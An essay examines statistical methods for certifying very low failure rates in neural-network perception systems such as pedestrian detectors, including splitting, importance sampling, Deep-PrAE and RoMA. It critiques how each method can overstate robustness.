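A wrong estimate does part of its damage through the decisions that rely on it. If a design team believes that the detector misses 0.5 pedestrians in 10,000, it may leave out a radar that would have caught nine in ten of those missed. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000 and the radar would have caught the same share, the car misses 2 in 10,000 instead of 0.2. Overestimating the miss rate leaves the car with a radar it doesn't need.

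A bad detector also goes into every car of that model. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that identical software lets a whole fleet learn together but can also make its cars fail at the same time. A faulty update, or a power cut that puts out the traffic lights, could affect hundreds of cars at once. Human drivers rarely fail simultaneously like this, and forecasts that treat failures as independent may not account for it.

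A false acceptance can also take years to discover, because it shows up only through accidents, and fatal ones are rare per mile. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimates that a car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it is safer than a human driver. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update can undo a safety level shown in this way. Crash counts alone aren't enough to judge a system either, because more crashes may mean a worse system or just more driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo note that public US crash reports lack exposure data such as miles travelled. Koopman (2024) gives an example of regulators pursuing a pattern of losses, a Tesla recall involving the company's AutoSteer function, for which he lists 956 crashes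 and 29 deaths. That case was not about a detector's test score, but a detector's hidden weakness could be discovered in much the same way.

The argument about late discovery is weaker for large fleets. Minor crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so evidence about them arrives sooner, as Koopman and Widen concede. A fleet with two million relevant encounters a year would miss about 400 of them if its miss rate were twice the limit, compared with 200 at the limit. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but detecting it would require someone to count both the misses and the encounters.

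### The cost of waiting

The best-known case against caution is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. It compares selling automated cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents one pair of scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than humans arrive in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives over the long term, and in most scenarios it also saved more in the near term.

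These are results of assumptions, and RAND is open about that. In Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the documentation of the model, the safety of the cars at introduction and their later improvement are inputs that the user supplies. Unanimity among the 500 scenarios is only as persuasive as the range of inputs behind them. Kalra also warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, and she puts the right answer somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (The article discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

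The RAND argument is about where to set the limit, and it doesn't justify generous estimates of whether a car meets it. RAND lists how to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety as an unsolved problem. If anything, a looser limit makes overestimating safety more dangerous. A car that is 10% more dangerous than a human driver will look 10% safer if its crash rate is underestimated by just 18%. For the same car to look 90% safer, the estimate would have to be one-eleventh of the true rate.

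Someone who takes the long view might even accept a car that drives worse than a human at first, as long as it improves quickly. Koopman and Widen object that this would expose today's road users to risk for the benefit of later ones. Averages can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, and *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* gives the example of fewer deaths in cars but more among cyclists. I think both objections rightly limit what a regulator may trade away, but people would still die during a delay.

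Statistical caution can also cause delay. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares Bayesian methods, which combine road data with a prior belief about the failure rate. In an example with 43 deaths, its conservative method needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the standard priors to support the same claim. The paper argues that this serves public safety because the method avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior. That is a good defence if the car is worse than it looks, but if the car is as good as it looks, the extra miles delay a car that would have protected people.

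The acceptance test should limit false alarms as well as misses. A test that counts only misses rewards a manufacturer for making the detector report a pedestrian at the slightest hint of one. On the figures from Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN would beat YOLO11m on such a test despite raising many false alarms. A car that brakes for every false alarm is more likely to be hit from behind, and its owner may switch the system off.

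### Weighing the two errors

Whether the strict rule or the lax one is better depends on how often each error happens and what it costs. Let q be the probability, after the test, that the detector exceeds the limit, C_A the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection. Approval has the lower expected loss if

q × C_A < (1 − q) × C_R

or, rearranged, if q < C_R / (C_A + C_R). If a false acceptance costs 19 times as much as a false rejection, the regulator should approve only when q is below 5%.

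This 5% differs from the α of a 95% bound because α limits how often bad detectors pass, while q also depends on how many bad detectors are submitted. Suppose 100 detectors are submitted for approval: 80 bad ones that miss 2 in 10,000 encounters, and 20 good ones that miss 0.1 in 10,000. The point-estimate rule approves about 32 bad detectors and 20 good ones, so q is 62%. The zero-miss rule approves 15 good ones and, four times out of five, no bad ones, so q is near 1%.

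To choose a rule before any testing, the regulator can compare expected losses per applicant, where b is the share of bad applicants:

expected loss = b × P(bad one passes) × C_A + (1 − b) × P(good one fails) × C_R + cost of the test

Ignoring the cost of the test, if 80% of applicants are bad, the zero-miss rule is better unless a false rejection is more than six times as serious as a false acceptance. If only 10% are bad, the zero-miss rule is better only if a false acceptance is at least about six times as serious as a false rejection.

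The costs themselves depend on what happens on the road without the detector. If human drivers miss a share p₀ of the same encounters, then roughly

C_A = N × T_A × (p − p₀) × h + S

C_R = N × T_R × (p₀ − p) × h

N is the number of encounters per year, h the harm per miss, T_A the time until someone discovers the false acceptance, and T_R the delay that a false rejection causes. S stands for side effects such as discarded safeguards and public backlash.

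Suppose p₀ is 1 in 10,000, the same as the limit, and the fleet has two million encounters a year, with one death for every ten misses. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) cites a US Department of Transportation value of $9.4 million for preventing a death. The two errors are then almost equally bad per year. Approving the detector with 2 misses per 10,000 causes 20 additional deaths, valued at $188 million, and rejecting the one with 0.1 fails to prevent 18 deaths, valued at $169 million.

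The asymmetry has to come from elsewhere, mainly from how long each error lasts. If a false acceptance takes three years to discover and a false rejection takes six months to correct, the false acceptance does 6.7 times as much harm, which justifies the zero-miss rule even if only 10% of applicants are unsafe. If discovery takes one year, the ratio falls to 2.2 and the point-estimate rule is better unless S is large.

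The miss rate p can also rise much further above the human driver's 1 in 10,000 than it can fall below it. A perfect detector would prevent that one miss, while a detector that misses 10 in 10,000 would add nine. But a detector that bad passes even the point-estimate rule only once in 2,000 tests, so bad luck in the sample will seldom hide a tenfold error. A reused test set could hide one, as could a mix of encounters that leaves out the hard ones.

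The regulator could also use the test that allows one miss in 47,400 encounters, which makes both errors less often than the zero-miss rule. It passes the bad detector 0.08% of the time and rejects the good one 8% of the time. If 10% of applicants are bad, discovery takes three years and the delay is six months, this test lowers the expected loss by about $13.5 million per applicant. It is worth running if each of the 17,400 additional encounters costs less than about $780.

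## Splitting and importance sampling: estimating failures too rare to count

If a regulator tightened the acceptance limit for the pedestrian detector from 1 missed encounter in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the shortest test it could pass would grow from about 30,000 to 3 million encounters without a miss. Measuring such a small failure probability takes even longer. With n plain random trials, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation as a share of p) is

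√((1 − p)/(n × p))

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which at p = 10⁻⁶ means 100 million trials. Testing in a simulator is still too slow. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial truck's driving software. At that rate, 3 million runs would take four and a half years.

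Failure probabilities too small to measure by plain sampling arise mostly around single images. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, point out that a few fragile inputs dominate the average failure probability over many inputs, so plain sampling can usually measure that average. But random noise added to one clear photograph of a pedestrian might produce a wrong label only once in ten billion draws.

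Splitting and importance sampling concentrate trials where failures are more likely, then correct the estimate for this bias. Both can make it feasible to estimate failure probabilities that would take too many ordinary random trials to measure. But any kind of failure that this sampling misses adds nothing to the estimate, so the result overstates robustness.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If one disturbance in ten brings a classifier some way toward failure, one in ten of those brings it further, and so on, the probability of passing through six such stages is 10⁻⁶. A modest sample is enough to estimate the probability of each stage. Structural engineers call the method subset simulation. It dates from the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes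 of polymer molecules, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

The method needs a score for closeness to failure. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use s, the difference between label scores in their integral for p, which reaches zero at a failure. Their adaptive version works as follows:

1. Draw N disturbances from the perturbation distribution, calculate the score s of each, and set the running estimate to 1.
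2. Set a level L that the top tenth of the scores reach. If L would be above zero, set it to zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above L. If L is zero, stop.
4. Discard the samples below L and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Give every sample M small random moves, undoing any move that takes it below L, and return to step 2.

The result is a product of conditional probabilities:

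p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The random moves in step 5 restore variety among the duplicated samples. They follow the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule, which keeps the samples distributed according to the perturbation distribution, restricted to disturbances above the level.

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the rest. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, missed the violations of 8 of the 172. On a much larger image network, a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever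 the noise was strong enough for plain sampling to find failures. This agreement is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about accuracy on the rarer failures that require splitting.

If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report an estimate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

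To use splitting on the pedestrian detector, the test team needs a simulator that can change an encounter slightly and run it again, which recorded footage doesn't allow. The score could be how late the detector reports the pedestrian, relative to the last moment the car could brake in time.

### The last-particle method

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that discards one sample, or particle, at a time. Each step removes the particle furthest from failure and makes its score the new level. It then copies another particle and applies t random moves to the copy, keeping it above that level. Discarding one of N particles multiplies the estimated failure probability by 1 − 1/N. If all the particles are failures after K steps, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^K.

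Suppose that every replacement were an independent draw from the disturbances above the level. K would then follow a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p, whose standard deviation is the square root of that mean. One step more or less changes the estimate by a share of about 1/N, so the relative error is approximately

√(−N ln p) / N = √(−ln p / N)

For p = 10⁻⁶, −ln p is 13.8, so with 1,000 particles the method takes 13,816 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 118. The relative error is about 12%. The next table applies the same formula to other probabilities and assumes 50 moves per step, which is typical of the paper's settings.

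| Failure probability | Ideal relative error, 1,000 particles | Network evaluations | Plain trials for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 0.46 million | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 0.69 million | 72 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 1.0 million | 48 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 17% | 1.4 million | 36 trillion |

At our original limit of 10⁻⁴, splitting saves little more than half the work, so a team would do better to count failures and keep the exact bound. The saving is much larger for rarer failures because the work grows with −ln p for splitting but with 1/p for plain sampling.

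The 2021 paper turns the method into a pass-or-fail test. The test certifies a network if the level is still below zero after m steps, with m chosen so that a network exactly at the failure limit passes with probability α. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, with 1,000 particles and α = 5%, m is about 14,010. In the ideal case, a network with a failure probability of 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ then passes 90% of the time. A plain test would need nearly 90 million trials to distinguish that network from one at the limit equally well.

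Most of the paper's experiments use only two particles, which reduces computation but raises the risk of a false rejection. At a limit of 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, the test takes at most 167 steps with two particles and 1,470 with twenty. By the same Poisson formula, a network needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ to pass the two-particle test nine times out of ten, compared with 10⁻³³ for twenty particles. On 100 ImageNet photographs per network, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the two-particle test certified 81% of images for ResNet50 under the weakest noise and 59% under the strongest. It used about 1,200 to 1,500 network evaluations per image.

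### What happens when the random moves mix poorly

The Poisson formula and the error probability α both depend on independent replacements, but a real replacement starts as a copy of another particle. The random moves "mix" well if they carry each copy far enough that its starting point no longer matters. Tit and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that the distribution of the results approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as t grows, if the moves are suitable. A tester can't tell from this whether 40 moves are enough for a particular network. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the splitting estimate is unbiased, but the proof also assumes exact resampling.

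Poor mixing tends to make the estimate too low. If the copies stay close together, few of them reach higher scores, so each new level lies only slightly above the last. The algorithm then uses too many levels, and each extra one multiplies the estimate by 0.1. The algorithm can also miss a whole group of failures. Noise might cause a pedestrian to be classified as "background" or as "cyclist", and if all the survivors of an early level are closer to "cyclist", small moves may never reach the "background" failures, even if those are more common.

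The 2021 paper may contain an example. The two-particle method, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 40 moves per step, was tested on 225 combinations of network and safety property from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It certified nine combinations in which a formal verifier had found the property to be violated. Tit and colleagues attribute this to the limit being too high, but I find it at least as likely that the particles got stuck outside the failure region. These networks have only five inputs, so a failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would measure about one ten-billionth of the range in each direction. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, including the nine false ones, so agreement between runs is no evidence that the moves mix well.

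The 2023 paper by Tit and colleagues shows the problem more directly. For one MNIST digit with a reference failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the splitting algorithm of Webb and colleagues gave much lower estimates unless it made at least 500 moves per level. For ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph, the reference value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the same algorithm returned zero even with many samples and moves. The MNIST reference comes from a long run of the paper's own method, so it is not an independent check. The zero for ResNet18 is certainly wrong, though, because the paper's method found disturbances that change the label.

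That method uses gradients, which describe how the failure score changes with each pixel. They can be computed by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes how to adjust a network in training. Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo use the gradients to propose moves toward failure, and an acceptance rule keeps the samples in the right proportions. A hard cut-off at each level would make the gradient useless, so the method replaces it with a smooth penalty for distance from failure and gradually makes the penalty stricter. On the MNIST digit, it needed 10 moves or fewer per stage. It can't test a system whose gradients are unavailable, such as a supplier's sealed detector.

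Tit and colleagues also prove that the gradient-informed estimate is unbiased. Their proof requires only that the moves preserve the right distribution, not that they mix well. However, being unbiased doesn't make an estimate from a single run reliable. An estimator that returned zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a thousand times the true value in the remaining run would be unbiased, but a team that ran it once would almost certainly overstate robustness. Tit and colleagues note that rare-event estimates tend to be too low in most runs, balanced by a few that are far too high.

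A tester can increase the number of moves until the estimate stops rising, or compare the method with plain sampling under stronger noise. These checks can expose poor mixing but can't rule it out, so an estimate from splitting, unlike the exact binomial bound, is not an upper bound at a stated confidence.

### A learned score, and a bound in the wrong direction

The difference between two label scores may also be a poor guide to where the failures are. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a learned score. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. In a test on MNIST, with failures common enough for plain sampling to give the true probability, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional score, which consistently overestimated the failure probability. But the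 algorithm treats a high learned score as a failure, so it will not count a new kind of failure that looks unlike the known ones.

SCARCE also comes with an "upper envelope" that limits how far the estimate can rise above the true failure probability, even if the user stops early. A regulator could easily misread this as an upper bound on the failure probability itself. At 95% confidence, Ville's inequality implies that the true probability is at least one-twentieth of the estimate. This protects a manufacturer against an estimate that is far too pessimistic, but the estimate can still fall any distance below the truth, which is the error that leads to a false acceptance. Even this guarantee assumes that the random moves don't inflate the expected share at any level.

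### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling draws the trials from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then gives each failure a weight that undoes the change. If q is the probability density of the inputs in use and r is the density of the proposal, the estimate from n draws x₁, …, xₙ from r is

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of q(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ) over all draws that fail

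Suppose a tenth of pedestrian encounters happen at night, and the test team raises that share to half in its tests. Each miss at night then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a miss, and each miss by day as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For the detector described earlier, which misses ten times as often at night as by day, the estimate still averages 0.95 in 10,000, the correct value for the original mix. But the same accuracy takes only about 4% fewer trials, because the detector still succeeds in most night encounters. A large reduction requires a proposal under which failures are common, and the team has to know roughly where the failures are to construct one.

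Images make this harder. If disturbances affect each pixel value independently, a draw's weight is the product of one ratio per value. With 3,072 values, a ratio of 1.01 for each gives a weight of more than 10¹³. A few draws can then outweigh all the others. Webb and colleagues chose splitting for this reason.

### The missed failure region

A proposal that concentrates on some failures can miss others without leaving any sign in the data. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a standard normal variable x that causes a failure when it is very high or very low. For example, suppose x is the brightness of the scene, in standard deviations from the average, and the detector fails in extreme glare (x ≥ 5) and extreme darkness (x ≤ −4.5). Glare failures have a probability of 0.29 × 10⁻⁶ and darkness failures 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the total failure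 probability p is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

The team knows about the glare and centres its proposal at x = 5. About half the draws now fail, and 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.29 × 10⁻⁶ with an apparent relative error of 2.4%. Each draw has a chance of about 10⁻²¹ of falling in the dark region, so the estimate misses the failures there and is thirteen times too low. The detector appears to meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ comfortably, but its true failure probability is almost four times that limit. The formula is still unbiased, but only because a draw in the dark region, which practically never happens, would carry an enormous weight.

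More draws from the same proposal only make the wrong value look more precise. The team could take a tenth of its draws from the original distribution as a safeguard, but those 1,000 draws would have only a 0.3% chance of including any darkness failures.

For normally distributed inputs, a reliable proposal needs a centre at every "dominating point", which is roughly the most likely failure in each separate part of the failure region. Methods that learn the proposal from earlier samples may find only some of these points. The cross-entropy method, for example, fits a proposal of a fixed shape to the failures found so far. If that shape has a single peak, the method may concentrate on one group of failures and miss the rest.

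### Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues respond by estimating an upper bound on p instead of p itself. Their method, Deep-PrAE, depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if an input causes a failure, making any of its components more extreme never removes the failure. Suppose that the two components are fog density and darkness. If the detector copes with one combination, it must then also cope with every combination that has no more of either. One successful trial therefore clears a whole rectangle of conditions, and Deep-PrAE uses these rectangles in two stages:

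1. Collect failures and successes with any search method, and train a neural network to separate them. Shift the network's threshold until the region it calls safe lies entirely inside the rectangles that successful trials have cleared. Everything else counts as failure.
2. Find all the dominating points of this enlarged failure region by mathematical optimisation, place a peak of the proposal at each, and estimate the region's probability by importance sampling.

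Under the assumption, the enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least p. A poor first-stage network makes the bound more conservative but still valid. The second-stage sampling still has random error, which the theory bounds below a chosen share of p with a chosen confidence.

Arief and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy method with a single peak found only one of the points and underestimated the probability by about half, even though its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method did well with two peaks, but a tester rarely knows the right number of peaks in advance. The bounds from Deep-PrAE contained the true value throughout.

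In their other experiment, a simulated automated car followed a human-driven one whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute. With 10,000 samples, plain sampling found no crashes, while Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds on the crash probability. They report that checking a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1% takes 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The 1% is the random error of the bound and doesn't include the gap between the bound and the true crash rate, which nobody knows for this example.

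The car-following problem has 15 random inputs and no camera. Monotonicity is implausible for pixels, since making one brighter can either help or harm a detector. It is more believable for a few physical quantities such as fog and darkness, but it can fail there too, since streetlights that come on at dusk may make a pedestrian easier to see. A team can partly check the assumption by looking for a success under conditions more extreme in every respect than those of a known failure. Finding one disproves monotonicity and removes the upper bound's guarantee. Deep-PrAE also assumes normally distributed inputs, although Arief and colleagues expect it can be extended to some other distributions.

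### Finding failures without measuring their probability

Some methods search for failures without estimating their probability. Warner and colleagues applied two of them to Torc Robotics' truck software, mentioned above. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise shifts its perceived position. The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an agent to choose harmful noise, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs after 1,000 training runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which learns to generate a variety of failures, caused nine collisions in 300 runs after the same amount of training, but its noise was much more probable under the assumed noise model than the noise from adaptive stress testing.

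The nine collisions are useful to engineers. In four of them the truck could not have braked hard enough, while the other five pointed to faults in the planning software. But 94.6% and 3% are the searches' success rates, not the truck's failure probabilities, and they can't be converted without weights. A search that finds no collisions is also weak evidence that the truck is safe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on control systems, notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A regulator who wants an upper bound on the truck's collision probability has to use the 2,000 plain runs, which put it at no more than 15 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, in this scenario and under the assumed noise.

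## Fitting a curve to the tail: RoMA and other extrapolated failure rates

Splitting and importance sampling reach rare failures by moving the trials toward them. Another group of methods keeps the random trials and fits a curve to the results. The tester records how close each disturbed image came to producing a wrong output, fits a standard distribution to these scores, and estimates from it the share of scores that would lie beyond the point of failure. A thousand trials without a failure can then give an estimated failure probability of one in a billion, while counting failures in the same trials can only show that the probability is below about 3 in 1,000. The difference comes from assuming that the fitted curve is right in a region without data. If the true distribution falls more slowly there than the fitted curve, the method overstates robustness.

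### How RoMA works

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, present a method of this kind, whose name stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on a supplier's sealed detector. For each image, RoMA takes these steps:

1. Draw n random disturbances up to a set size and run the network on each disturbed image.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. (Confidences are scores for the labels, scaled to add up to 1.)
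3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
4. If they fail, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, and test again. Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal curve. If they still fail, stop without a result.
5. Calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the scores, and read off the failure probability:

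p = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The threshold c is the confidence at which a wrong answer counts as a failure, set to 60% in the experiments. If the scores went through the Box-Cox transformation, c has to go through it too.

In one example with 10,000 disturbed images, the transformed threshold lies 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain about one failure, and with exactly one, the 95% upper bound from counting would be 4.7 in 10,000. RoMA gives a point estimate without a bound. Even if the normal curve is exactly right, that estimate is uncertain because μ and s are calculated from a sample. With 1,000 samples and a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is one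 in a billion, but a 95% upper bound would be roughly four times that.

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a VGG16 network and 1,000 disturbances per image. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Only 1,282 images had scores that passed the normality test without a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for about 90% of the images. The averages leave out the rest, so they overstate robustness if the missing images are more fragile.

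The 60% threshold can also hide failures. In another example, the highest wrong-label confidence averages 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and RoMA's robustness estimate is 95.91%. But a wrong label with more than half the total confidence always scores higher than the right one, so the network mislabels about half of these disturbed images. Levy and Katz justify the threshold on the grounds that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. That may work in a cockpit, but a car still has to brake for a pedestrian that its detector labels "background" with low confidence.

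### Agreement within one percentage point

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The unsafe share of the volume is then the exact failure probability for uniform random inputs. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks, whose failure probabilities ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values on all six, but too low on four. For the most robust network, the estimate was 9.64% instead of 10.60%.

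The comparison also included five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Exact Count reached the time limit on all five, so RoMA's robustness scores of 97.21% to 99.18% have no exact results to compare with.

Failures this common don't test the extrapolation, because counting the failures among 10,000 random inputs would also come within one percentage point of the true rate at least 95% of the time. An error of one percentage point is a hundred times the pedestrian detector's acceptance limit of 1 in 10,000.

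Another experiment in the same paper shows that this kind of agreement is possible even when the normal curve doesn't fit. Levy and colleagues added typing errors to sentences that two language models had to classify as positive or negative. The scores failed the Anderson-Darling test even after the transformation, but the estimated robustness was 94.44% for one model and 93.94% for the other, close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by trying every possible typing error. They take this as a sign that RoMA may be useful even when the scores aren't normally distributed, which is reasonable for failure rates around 6%. But it also means a close match at such rates is no evidence for the shape of the tail.

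### How a slightly heavier tail changes the answer

Suppose that when a pedestrian photograph is randomly disturbed, a classifier's confidence in a wrong label averages 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A wrong label counts as a failure if its confidence reaches 60%, which is six standard deviations above the mean. If the confidence scores are normally distributed, the failure probability is about one in a billion.

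Now suppose that for one disturbance in a hundred, perhaps a smear across the person's head, the score comes from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5. The standard deviation of all the scores rises only to 5.07 points. The table compares the true share of scores above several thresholds with the share under a single normal curve that has the same overall mean and standard deviation.

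| Threshold | True share above it | Fitted normal curve | True share ÷ fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 16.0% | 16.2% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.41% | 2.44% | 1.0 |
| 45% | 0.20% | 0.16% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 |
| 55% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 |
| 60% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8,000 |

If failures in a validation were as common as those in the synthetic networks, the validation would fall in the top row or above it, where the curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. But at the threshold that matters, the fitted curve underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 8,000.

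The normality test would pass the mixed scores almost as often as truly normal ones. The cumulative shares of the two distributions never differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points, while the shares in a sample of 1,000 vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. The test's null hypothesis is that the scores are normal, so they pass unless the sample provides enough evidence against it, which a smaller sample is less likely to do. RoMA makes passing even easier by choosing λ to fit the same scores that it then tests.

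A better test wouldn't solve the problem. If 1 disturbance in 100,000 makes the network fail outright, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a disturbance, and no test can detect one that isn't in the sample. Without an assumption about the tail, the tester has to rely on the rule of three again.

### gRoMA: averaging over images

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend the method to a whole class of images in *gRoMA*. Their tool runs RoMA on a sample of correctly labelled images, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. They tested a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, although all the airplane pictures showed the Airbus A320-200. They report that the chance of an error larger than 5 percentage points is below 0.16% for every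 class.

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounds on the individual values, and an image's robustness can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With that range, 100 images and a margin of 5 points, the inequality only guarantees that the average is too high by more than the margin in at most 61% of samples. Levy and colleagues obtained their much smaller figure by again assuming normality and limiting the range to five standard deviations on either side of the mean. This assumption is hard to believe, because most images score close to 100% and a few score far lower. The cat images in the earlier VGG16 experiment averaged 97.1% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and a normal curve with those values would put more than a third of the images above 100%.

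A network that is perfectly robust on 100 random images may still fail completely on up to 3% of all images, at 95% confidence. Testing more images would lower this limit, but testing more disturbances per image would not. The score also leaves out every image that the network mislabels without any disturbance, about 6% of the test set for this DenseNet.

### The proposal to certify emergency braking at 10⁻⁹

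Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use these tools for approvals. An authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances. The developer would then use RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound is within the limit. Requiring the authority to publish its limit before the test is a good idea whatever method the developer uses.

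The case study is an automatic emergency brake with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, a figure taken from aviation. This limit is divided among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. The developer samples images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, applies RoMA to each, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

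The case study contains no measured results and specifies no network, data set, sample size or failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a "structured proof-of-concept" and say that full validation would require a real deployed system. Yet they conclude that their framework, applied to an emergency brake, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate". The evidence they cite for RoMA's accuracy is the comparison with Exact Count, which they wrongly describe as agreement on ACAS Xu networks.

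They also point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Direct testing needs ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. For a Hoeffding margin of 10⁻⁹, the developer needs

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

In gRoMA, n is the number of images, each with its own set of disturbances. Processing n images at a million per second would take about 73,000 years.

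A developer could avoid this by narrowing the range, as in the gRoMA experiment. If RoMA's estimates for the sampled images all lie within 10⁻⁸ of each other, and the developer uses 10⁻⁸ as the range, 230 images are enough. But suppose that one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian whom the detector misses in 1% of disturbances. Those images alone bring the average failure probability to 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the limit. A sample of 230 has a 79% chance of containing none of them, and the detector would then be certified despite exceeding the limit.

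Even a valid bound would leave two further gaps. The limit is per hour, while RoMA gives a probability per disturbed image, and converting between them requires more assumptions. The sample also includes only images with a correct detection, so a brake that often fails to detect pedestrians in clear images could still pass.

Levy and Perl acknowledge many of the weaknesses. They write that the method loses its mathematical basis if the scores aren't normally distributed, and that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures, leading to the certification of an unsafe system. They also note that industry has not yet adopted the tools, that the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the tested range, and that a badly chosen range may not reflect the real hazards. They warn that Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, is so conservative that developers may have to retrain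 or abandon systems that are safe enough.

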